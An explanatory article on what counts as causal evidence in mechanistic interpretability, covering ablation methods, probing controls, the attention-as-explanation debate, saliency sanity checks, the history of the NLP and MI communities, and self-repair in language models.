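# What counts as causal evidence in mechanistic interpretability, and how far researchers agree

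## What a causal claim about a neural network says, and what agreement would mean

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research in which people try to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that cause it. Engineers design the training procedure, but they don't choose the millions or billions of internal numbers it sets, and nobody knows in advance what those numbers will compute. Researchers therefore study the trained network by measuring its parts, altering them and observing the effects.

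Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. A component's activations are the numbers it produces while processing a given input. After the last layer, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

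One feature of this design makes it convenient to study. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field with 27 authors, explain, every head and every MLP adds its output to a running total at each position, the residual stream:

state after layer *n* = token embedding + all attention outputs up to layer *n* + all MLP outputs up to layer *n*

The token embedding is the list of numbers that the token starts with. To find out what one head contributes, a researcher can remove its term from the sum and run the later layers on what remains. This is an intervention, which means changing an internal activation during a run to observe the effect on the output.

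Researchers can intervene on a neural network far more precisely than on a brain. With the same weights and input, a network produces the same activations every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. A chatbot's replies vary because software later draws each token from the network's final probabilities. So a researcher can run a sentence once, run it again with one attention head altered, and attribute any difference in the output to that change. A neuroscientist who silences a group of cells can never replay the same moment in the same animal with the cells left alone. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that neural networks should be much easier to understand than biological ones because they are closed, deterministic systems that we designed. This may be too optimistic, since an exact intervention shows that a change mattered but not why. Such interventions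 also require access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot usually lack.

### Three statements about one attention head

Some attention heads help a model continue a repeated sequence. Given the tokens A B C A B, the model should predict C. In a small two-layer transformer, researchers traced this ability to a combination of two kinds of head. A head in the first layer writes information about the previous token into each position. A head in the second layer, called an induction head, uses that information to find the token that followed B last time.

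A researcher might make three claims about the induction head. The first is that the head is active when the behaviour occurs, since it attends to C on repeated sequences. The second is that the information can be read from the head, since a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) recovers the coming token from its output. The third is that the behaviour depends on the head, since the model stops predicting C without the head's contribution.

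Only the last of these is a causal claim, and the other two do not imply it. Later layers might ignore or overwrite what the head writes. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out the risk of overwriting in *PatchLens*, where they discuss the logit lens, a technique that applies the network's final scoring step to an intermediate layer to see which tokens its state is closest to. They describe a gap between what a model represents and what it uses. Researchers did run the intervention for induction heads, and Barez and colleagues report that removing these heads impaired the small model's ability to learn from earlier text in its prompt.

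Lincroft and colleagues illustrate the gap with an experiment on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model predicts Rome. They ran a second prompt about the Eiffel Tower, took the activation at the word "Tower" in layer 20, and copied it over the activation at the last fragment of "Colosseum" in the same layer. The model then predicted Paris. The logit lens had ranked *France* first and *Paris* third for the copied activation, so it gave a fair hint of the activation's content but predicted its effect poorly. They note that one such run shows only that the output depended on that site for that pair of prompts. The same information may also be elsewhere, and another pair of prompts may depend on other sites.

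Spelled out, then, a causal claim about a component has several blanks to fill. In the notation of Barez and colleagues the effect of an intervention is a subtraction:

effect = *M*(intact model) − *M*(model with the component's activation replaced)

Here *M* is some measure of the behaviour, such as accuracy, and the researcher averages the effect over a set of prompts. "This head causes the behaviour" is shorthand for a statement about a particular measure, set of prompts and replacement value. The measured effect may change if any of these changes.

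### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Researchers look for necessity, specificity and sufficiency in such effects, and a car radio can illustrate all three. Pulling the radio's fuse stops the music, so the fuse is necessary. The headlights and horn still work, so the effect is also specific to the radio. Disconnecting the battery stops the music too, but it also stops everything else, so the battery is necessary but not specific to the radio. To test sufficiency, a mechanic would take the receiver, the fuse, a battery and one speaker out of the car and wire them together on a bench. If music plays, those parts are sufficient.

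A component can easily have one of these properties without the others. If a car stereo has two speakers, the music keeps playing when either one fails, so neither speaker is necessary, although both produce sound. The stereo's fuse is both necessary and specific, but it doesn't produce the sound.

Barez and colleagues turn each property into a score:

- Necessity = 1 − (*M* with the component removed ÷ *M* of the intact model)
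- Sufficiency = *M* with everything except the component removed ÷ *M* of the intact model
- Specificity = size of the effect on the target behaviour ÷ total size of the effects on the target and a set of control behaviours

Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly, 18% when a researcher removes a group of components, and 63% when only that group is left working. Necessity is then 72 ÷ 90, or 0.8, and sufficiency is 63 ÷ 90, or 0.7. If the same removal also lowers accuracy by 9 percentage points on each of two control tasks, specificity is 72 ÷ (72 + 9 + 9), or 0.8. A researcher who picks control tasks very different from the target task will get an inflated specificity score.

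The ratios can also mislead when the questions have two possible answers, because guessing yields 50% accuracy. If removing components essential to the task lowers the model's accuracy from 90% to 50%, their necessity score is only 0.44. An empty group of components would score 0.56 for sufficiency. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each result with the result for the same number of randomly chosen components, which partly guards against these misleading scores.

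Researchers use the word "sufficient" in more than one sense. In the definition above, a component or group of components is sufficient if the behaviour still occurs when nothing else is working. Lincroft and colleagues call the layer-20 activation "causally sufficient" because it changed the answer to Paris while the rest of the network ran as normal. The activation accounts for the change in the answer, but it still depends on the rest of the network to produce one. In what follows, "sufficient" has the first meaning.

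### The claim, and three things agreement could mean

People often say that mechanistic interpretability researchers agree on two core tests. Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour. Researchers remove the component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, and see whether the behaviour fails. Circuit isolation tests whether a circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, is sufficient to produce it. They ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives.

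Barez and colleagues come close to this description. They write that researchers often consider a circuit faithful to the model if it is both necessary and sufficient. But they name two other procedures as the popular ways to validate a causal claim, and both swap activations between inputs chosen to fit a hypothesis. Their own protocol adds a specificity test and a swapping test to the core tests of necessity and sufficiency. They also call the lack of standardised evaluation a persistent challenge for the field.

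Whether the field "agrees" depends on what the agreement is supposed to cover. It could hold at any of three levels:

1. Causal claims require interventions.
2. Ablation and circuit isolation are the right interventions to use.
3. A given result from these tests licenses a given conclusion about the network.

The easiest of these agreements to find in print is that causal claims require interventions. Barez and colleagues make it a criterion of mechanistic work that an analysis intervenes on the model and establishes cause and effect, and they count probing only once someone uses its findings to intervene. *Causal Mediation Analysis*, a set of university lecture slides for CS 221M, lists ablation, swapping and steering (pushing activations in a chosen direction) as interventions that change behaviour causally, "as opposed to probing". *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a definition by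 Ayonrinde and Jaburi under which a valid explanation must be falsifiable, refer to real entities inside the model and trace a continuous, step-by-step causal chain rather than a statistical correlation. This definition requires considerably more than an effect from one intervention. Some of this agreement is also true by definition. If research must include intervention to be "mechanistic", a researcher who only trains probes is outside the field and so does not count as a dissenter within it.

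Researchers can agree that intervening is necessary and still disagree about which interventions to use. For example, they may disagree about what value should replace a head's activation, or whether removing a head is a fair test when other heads can do the same job. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) found "little unity in the field" and wrote that most studies used ad-hoc evaluations and shared no theoretical foundations. Two years later, Barez and colleagues still describe the metrics of different methods as incompatible.

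Researchers can agree on the result of an intervention and still disagree about the mechanism behind it. As Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Position*, "Validation is not identification." A test shows what happened when someone intervened. To conclude that they have found the mechanism, researchers also need an identification assumption, a condition that must hold before an observed effect supports one particular causal conclusion. For instance, when researchers copy an activation from one run to another, they assume that the copy does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. If it does, the output may change for reasons that have little to do with how the model usually works. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction, calling the claim that an intervention changes a behaviour much weaker than the claim that someone has precisely identified the mechanism behind it.

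### What is known about researchers' opinions

No published survey seems to have asked researchers what they accept as causal evidence. The closest is an interview study at Northeastern University, known from its *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (3 November 2025). The sheet invites researchers to a 15- to 30-minute conversation about their experiences with mechanistic interpretability techniques, their "pain points", their perceptions and their projects. No results appear to be public. Three of the four investigators later co-wrote *PatchLens*, but the studies in that paper tested a teaching tool on non-experts. Even published interviews might not show what researchers accept as causal evidence, because the sheet does not list standards of evidence among its topics.

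Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed a wider field, asking 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used some method for explaining AI models. Fifteen had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, 13 had relied on sanity checks and 12 had used quantitative metrics. Eight had either assumed that the explanation was faithful to the model or not evaluated whether it was. We can learn rather little about ablation or circuits from these answers, since 24 of the 34 had used feature attribution, which scores parts of the *input* by their influence on the output. Respondents were also describing a single project, and some may well hold standards that they had no time to meet.

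Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model answer 20 fixed questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classed 19% of the papers as mechanistic interpretability and found that 56% of all the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness. The team checked only 25 of the model's answers by answering the same questions by hand, and agreed with 88% of them. A more important limitation is that the 56% figure doesn't show which tests researchers ran or what they thought those tests proved.

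We have to infer how far researchers agree from what they write and build, and each kind of source has its own bias. Research papers show which tests authors expect reviewers to accept, though the authors themselves may want stronger evidence. Papers are also hard to interpret. When Lin and Liu had two people judge from the titles and abstracts of 30 papers whether the authors disclosed their assumptions, the two agreed on only 57% of the papers. Guides and benchmarks show what their makers recommend, but not whether others follow them.

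Even a review with many authors may not represent the field's collective opinion. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has about 30 authors from 18 organisations, but it includes a notice that its views are a synthesis and not necessarily those of any individual author. Thirty people are also a small part of the field. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, put attendance at a single workshop in 2025 at over 600.

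Public disputes are useful because people in them say outright what they reject. But they over-represent people who enjoy arguing, and some are as much about credit as about evidence. For example, *Mechanistic?* (2024) recounts how researchers from computational linguistics complained on social media that a newer community with its own norms was rediscovering their tools.

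## How two research communities came to ask for interventions

The agreement that causal claims require interventions grew out of arguments between about 2018 and 2021. Researchers then usually explained a network by observing it, such as by measuring how well a classifier could decode its activations, how much weight its attention mechanism gave each word, or which pixels of an image seemed to matter. Critics showed that such observations can look convincing yet reveal little about how the network reached its answer.

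Many of these critics belonged to the natural language processing (NLP) interpretability community, which had studied language models since about 2016 and published mainly at computational linguistics conferences. The MI community formed later, around a series of articles on image models that began in 2020. Many of its members took up the subject because they were worried about AI safety.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

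To find out whether a language model represents parts of speech, researchers run sentences through it, record the activation at each word, and train a probe to predict from that activation whether the word is a noun, a verb and so on. The model stays unchanged. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about parts of speech, but that alone does not show that the model has worked out the grammar.

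But the probe may itself have learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, noted that if activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. They therefore also trained each probe on a meaningless task, called a control task. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. They subtracted a probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real task and called the difference selectivity.

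They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's accuracy on the real task is poor evidence about ELMo, since it did almost as well on meaningless tags. Selectivity could also change a conclusion about the model. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

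Control tasks assume that activations hold no information about random tags, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. An activation that identifies a word already provides much of what a probe needs to memorise that word's tag. The paper's method prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier. It scored 74.48% on a random-tag task, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

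Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information can be read from the model's activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted the information to test whether a model uses it. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, removed the directions that the probe relied on from the activations, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the edited activations to the layer that predicts words. If the predictions got worse, the model had presumably been using the property. Since deleting any directions may make predictions worse, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

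The model was BERT, which Google trained to fill in missing words and released in 2018. In the main experiment, BERT's input included the words it had to predict, and it got about 94% of them right before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after deleting the property (%) | Word prediction after deleting random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
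| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could find the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% from guessing, but deleting this information did no harm. So a property can be easy to decode from a layer without affecting what follows. Across the six properties the team tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion, though six cases are too few to establish much.

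The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks. The team deleted 738 of the 768 directions in a BERT activation, so deleting as many at random was almost as destructive. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead of visible ones, its accuracy was 4.67% after either deletion. By the team's own rule, a deletion that does no more harm than its random control is no evidence that the model uses the property. A finding of no damage is also limited, because the team edited only the end of the network in this experiment. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have processed phrase boundaries earlier, and they go on to examine this by applying the method to other layers.

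### Attention maps and the choice of intervention

An attention mechanism gives each word in the input a weight, and the network combines the words' activations in proportion to these weights. Many papers coloured the words by weight and presented the picture as an explanation of the output.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explained a model's output, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the output. They tested both predictions on recurrent networks, which read text word by word, in tasks such as classifying film reviews and detecting diabetes from hospital records.

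Jain and Wallace found weak agreement between the ranking of words by attention and a ranking by gradient, which estimates how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each word. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the averages ran from 0.08 to 0.47. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, they ran from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspected that the weaker agreement came from the recurrent layers, which mix information from the whole text into the activation at each word. Because of this mixing, a high weight on the position of "waste" need not mean that the word "waste" mattered.

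They then overwrote the attention weights. The model gave one film review a score of 0.01, which is very negative, with most attention on "waste". With different weights that emphasised "was", the score was still 0.01. For each input, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while leaving the output nearly unchanged, and they often found weights that differed by nearly the maximum possible amount. Records that the model classed as diabetic were an exception, probably because a few decisive words had to keep their weight.

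These experiments were already interventions, but Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace had intervened. A network learns its attention weights together with its other layers, so replacing the weights alone may create a combination that the model would never produce. The search was also very permissive because it chose new weights separately for each input. The average film review in the dataset has 179 words, which can be weighted in a great many ways that give the same score. Jain and Wallace also had not measured how much attention normally varies. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point, the weights for patients without diabetes varied considerably from model to model.

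They also tested whether attention improved performance. On a set of news articles, a model that had to weight all words equally had an F1 score of 0.960 (the maximum is 1), against 0.964 with normal attention. Because attention made so little difference, there was little reason to expect rearranging the weights to change much, so this dataset could not settle the question.

For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the attention weights differed from the original's less than in the earlier search. They then used each set of weights to guide a simple network that sees every word in isolation. On film reviews, the network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The original weights also scored clearly higher on two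 of the other three tasks and tied on the third. So trained attention captures something about which words matter, and weights that yield the same predictions are not necessarily an equally good explanation.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative attention weights exist for some tasks, and that this should concern anyone who wants one faithful account of a prediction. They mainly argue that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether an explanation must be faithful to the model or only plausible. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends that researchers who want to find out which input words mattered use saliency methods, which are designed for that purpose. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still described the debate as unlikely to end soon.

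### Saliency maps that survive a scrambled model

Saliency methods already had problems. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by its supposed importance to a classifier's output. The simplest kind shows the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, so it describes an effect and not just a correlation. But other methods modify the gradient to get a cleaner picture, and people often judged the picture by whether it looked sensible.

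Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depended on the model at all. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, until nothing the models had learned was left. A map that explains what a model has learned ought to change as the weights are replaced. Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps did change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, did not change at any stage, and neither did maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM.

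The team also trained models on shuffled labels. These models memorised the labels of over 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the model had learned to recognise it. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained model. With integrated gradients, another popular method, a bird in a test photograph stayed visible in the map after the team randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the map's values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the output, lost their relation to the original map almost as soon as the randomisation began.

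A method's results on these checks depend partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports experiments on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, even Guided Backpropagation picked out the right object and gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. Passing the checks also cannot show that a map is right, because nobody knows what the correct map looks like. Adebayo and colleagues themselves offered the checks as grounds for rejecting a method.

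Much of this criticism concerned controls more than interventions. Testing a method on random tags or random weights reveals whether it gives impressive results when there is nothing to find, but can't show that a network uses what the method finds. Showing that requires changing the activations, as Elazar's team did, and an intervention needs a control just as much as a probe does.

### Where the word "mechanistic" came from

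Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distance his work from saliency maps. In posts from 2024, which *Mechanistic?* reprints, he recalls a walk with a senior colleague shortly before he left Google Brain, the research group where Adebayo's team also worked. The colleague had lost patience with saliency maps and told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would persuade such sceptics to reconsider. The term first appeared in public in March 2020, in the Circuits articles that he and other OpenAI researchers published on the website Distill.

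Olah contrasted highlighting important pixels with working out the algorithm that a network's weights carry out. A 2021 report from the AI company Anthropic gave the first explicit definition, comparing the work to a programmer's attempt to recover readable source code from a compiled program. Neither description mentions interventions. One could in principle reverse-engineer a network by reading its weights, and the organisers of a 2024 workshop still defined the field as reverse engineering done "often by examining the weights and activations". The word "mechanistic" has a causal sense, since in philosophy a causal mechanism is what turns causes into effects, but the early definitions left it implicit.

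Circuit analysis was a real departure in computer vision, where saliency methods dominated, but much less of one in language. Several of the Circuits researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. By then, NLP researchers had been studying attention, probes and individual neurons for about five years. NLP researchers had also run a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018, and had developed some of the interventions. Activation patching, copying an activation from one run into another, appeared in two papers in 2020, one of them at BlackboxNLP. But a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading MI researcher, credited the technique to a 2022 paper.

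The communities also published in different places. Until mid-2023, most MI work appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety argued against publishing because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know the MI community existed. Forum posts are hard to find with academic tools. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found 23 publications from 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning".

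In 2023, after MI researchers had begun submitting to academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that they were neglecting earlier work. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that a new paper on controlling language models failed to engage with about five years of relevant work. Jacob Andreas, another NLP researcher, joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Much of the complaint was about credit, but the neglected work also included better baselines, and researchers who rediscover probing without control tasks are likely to repeat mistakes that others made in 2018.

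This history comes mostly from the NLP side. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who wrote *Mechanistic?*, both worked in NLP interpretability before the MI community took shape, and Wiegreffe co-wrote the defence of attention described above. But they discussed the paper with Olah and Nanda, and credit the MI community with much of the field's popularity.

By 2024 the two communities had partly merged. NLP researchers were calling their own work "mechanistic" and speaking at MI meetings. MI researchers were submitting to general machine learning conferences, though seldom to specialised NLP venues, and had taken up gradient-based attribution, the family of methods that the term "mechanistic" was supposed to exclude.

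Methods have continued to pass between the two communities since then. Barez and colleagues teach Hewitt and Liang's control tasks in their 2026 survey. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines patching with probes that predict which activations will succeed when patched, and checks the probes against shuffled labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses similar controls and argues that ablating a single direction does not test necessity. These papers show that the older controls are in use, but not how common they are or whether the two groups now read each other's work more widely. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka say that the clash led to productive dialogue, but their account of it largely follows Saphra and Wiegreffe's and adds little independent evidence.

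### Four meanings, one of them causal

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways in which people use "mechanistic interpretability". Only one of them requires causal evidence.

| Meaning | What it covers | Requires a causal claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that explains a network through its internal causal mechanisms | Yes |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | No |
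| Narrow cultural | Any research from the MI community | No |
| Broad cultural | Any research on AI interpretability, especially of language models | No |

A probing study without interventions is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one. Two researchers could therefore both say they do mechanistic work and have quite different ideas of what evidence they should provide.

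Saphra and Wiegreffe also write that current MI research "rarely makes reference to causality". If that were true of the field's experiments, researchers would agree on interventions mainly in their definitions. But Saphra and Wiegreffe give no count of papers, and elsewhere they say that MI researchers who study attention validate their results causally more often than earlier NLP researchers did. Both statements could be true, and the first is better evidence about vocabulary than about practice, because a researcher can remove an attention head and report the effect without using the word "causal".

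An even stricter definition requires an explanation to trace a complete causal path from the model's input through its internal activations to its output. Its advocates include Mueller and colleagues and the researchers who developed causal abstraction, a formal account of when a simple algorithm describes a network. Induction heads, one of the field's best-known findings, would not meet this standard unless researchers also explained how the model recognises that a sequence is repeating and how it turns the head's output into a prediction. Saphra and Wiegreffe judged in 2024 that the definition would exclude most early MI work and that few researchers had adopted it.

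It has since gained some support from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who proposed their causal definition of the field expressly to separate it from other kinds of interpretability. Barez and colleagues ask for an intervention, which is a weaker requirement. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka ask for neither, defining mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Their classification includes both methods that only observe a network and methods that intervene on it.

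## Ablation and what removing a component shows

Before running an ablation, a researcher has to choose a value to replace the component's activation, which is harder than it looks. Even setting a head's output to zero is a choice of replacement, because the later layers use zero in their calculations as they would any other number.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, put the main options into one notation. Write *A*(*x*) for the component's activation on prompt *x*, *M*(*x*) for the intact model's output, and *M*(*x*, *a*) for the output when *a* replaces *A*(*x*). Then

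importance = average over prompts *x* of *L*(*M*(*x*, *a*), *M*(*x*))

Here *L* is a loss that grows as the altered model's predictions move away from the intact model's. The methods differ only in *a*:

| Ablation | Value of *a* |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | the average of *A*(*x′*) over the task's prompts |
| Resample | *A*(*x′*), where *x′* is another prompt, usually drawn at random |
| Counterfactual | *A*(*x′*), where *x′* is a copy of *x* with the relevant detail changed |
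| Optimal | the constant that makes the importance score as small as possible |

The choice of replacement value can change the result a great deal. Suppose we measure a model by its logit difference, its score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer. This difference equals 1 + *h*, where *h* is one head's contribution. On our prompt *h* is 5, so the intact model scores 6. On average *h* is 2, and on a counterfactual prompt with a different right answer *h* is −1.

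- Zero ablation gives 1 + 0 = 1, a drop of 5.
- Mean ablation gives 1 + 2 = 3, a drop of 3.
- Resample ablation, with the counterfactual prompt as the other input, gives 1 − 1 = 0, a drop of 6.

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Zero ablation measures everything the head adds, including what it adds on every prompt, while mean ablation measures only how much more it adds on this prompt than on average. If the head contributed 5 on every prompt, zero ablation would show a drop of 5 and the other two methods would show none.

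Researchers have not settled on one ablation method. Li and Janson cite eight papers that use zero ablation, six that use mean ablation and five that use resample ablation, and describe a "lack of consensus on best practices". Two teams that both report ablating a head may therefore have measured different things.

### Activations the model never produces

A replacement value can lower performance in two ways. It removes information about the prompt that later layers needed, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It may also give those layers false information, so that they process the prompt as if it were a different one or receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing.

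Optimal ablation was designed to minimize spoofing. Zero, the mean, a randomly resampled activation and the optimal constant do not depend on the prompt being tested, so replacing a component's activation with any of them deletes the same information. If zero ablation does more damage than optimal ablation, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers often use because it is small and open. The prompts were sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated each attention head and MLP in turn, then checked how closely each method's ranking of components matched the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which limits spoofing by keeping most of the prompt the same.

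| Ablation | Agreement with the counterfactual ranking (1 = identical) | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, zero ablation did nine times as much damage as replacing its output with the optimal constant. If Li and Janson are right, almost 90% of that damage came from spoofing. Zero ablation also distorted the ranking of components, so it may pick out the wrong heads as well as exaggerate their importance.

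In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), researchers cut a model down to the parts needed for one task. They had to keep more components when they replaced the rest with zeros than when they used averages. Their explanation is that zeroing even an irrelevant component can push relevant ones in later layers into unfamiliar states.

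Optimal ablation also has drawbacks. Researchers must search for a separate constant for each component and task, and by design they get the smallest drop in performance that any uninformative value could produce. Some spoofing may remain, since every possible value might carry false information. Counterfactual ablation needs pairs of prompts that match almost word for word, which may be impossible to write for many behaviours.

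### Later layers that compensate

Spoofing usually makes a component look more important than it is. Compensation by later layers has the opposite effect.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied compensation in a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured two effects for each layer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top-ranked next word. The total effect is the change in that score when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, ablation lowered the score by less than the direct effect, although one would expect it to lower the score by at least that much, and by more if later layers also relied on the layer's output.

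The team examined how the rest of the network responded to ablation. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more after they ablated attention layer 18 than it did in the intact network. Some late MLPs that normally lower the leading word's score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the ablated layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the size of the compensation.

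Earlier researchers suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, causes models to develop backups. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor robustness, but they call this conjecture.

A small drop after ablation is therefore poor evidence that a component is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues even argue that ablating a more important component is more likely to do little harm. Their result also makes it harder to say which component is responsible for an output. Layer 18 raises the score in the intact network and layer 20 raises it in the ablated one, and a researcher who compares only the final scores will miss both effects.

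Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single heads and on ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the right word's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2. The difference, 0.3, is self-repair. In several families of models, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, although it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the repair was larger than the original effect, and the model did better without the head.

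Perhaps 30% of this repair involves no backup component. Before a transformer scores the possible next words, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution has a larger effect on the scores. The amount of compensation also depends on the replacement value. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda checked the words on which the head mattered most and found that the divisor shrank on 91% of them under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. With another head in the last layer, where only this division could compensate, zero ablation sometimes raised the right word's score even though the head had been adding to it.

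More recent work suggests that later layers react to earlier ones all the time. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream without any intervention. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of the seven model families they examined, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average between neighbouring layers was around −0.2, which means that each layer, on average, partly cancelled what the one before it had written.

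When they then doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution, most clearly in the early layers. Patrawala and colleagues warn that removing a whole layer's contribution puts the model in an unnatural state, and that this compensation may have a different cause from the ordinary corrections. They found no such corrections in GPT-2. Much of what researchers know about ablation comes from GPT-2, and newer models may respond differently.

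### General damage and specific roles

A large drop in performance can also mislead. The component may matter to the task only because almost everything the model does depends on it, just as a car's radio and its other electronics all depend on the battery.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this in five open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters each. Their six tasks included addition, Boolean logic and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated which tenth of the model's components contributed most to the answer. They defined the task's circuit as the components that were in this top tenth for at least half of the prompts. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLPs as the components, and again with the individual neurons inside the MLPs.

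Removing any large group of components will probably do some harm. So they also removed a random group with the same number of components of each type, and built this control into their measure of necessity:

necessity = (accuracy without the random group − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the intact model

In the earlier example, accuracy fell from 90% to 18%, so necessity was 0.8 without a control. If removing a random group lowers accuracy to 80%, necessity drops to (80 − 18) ÷ 90, or 0.69.

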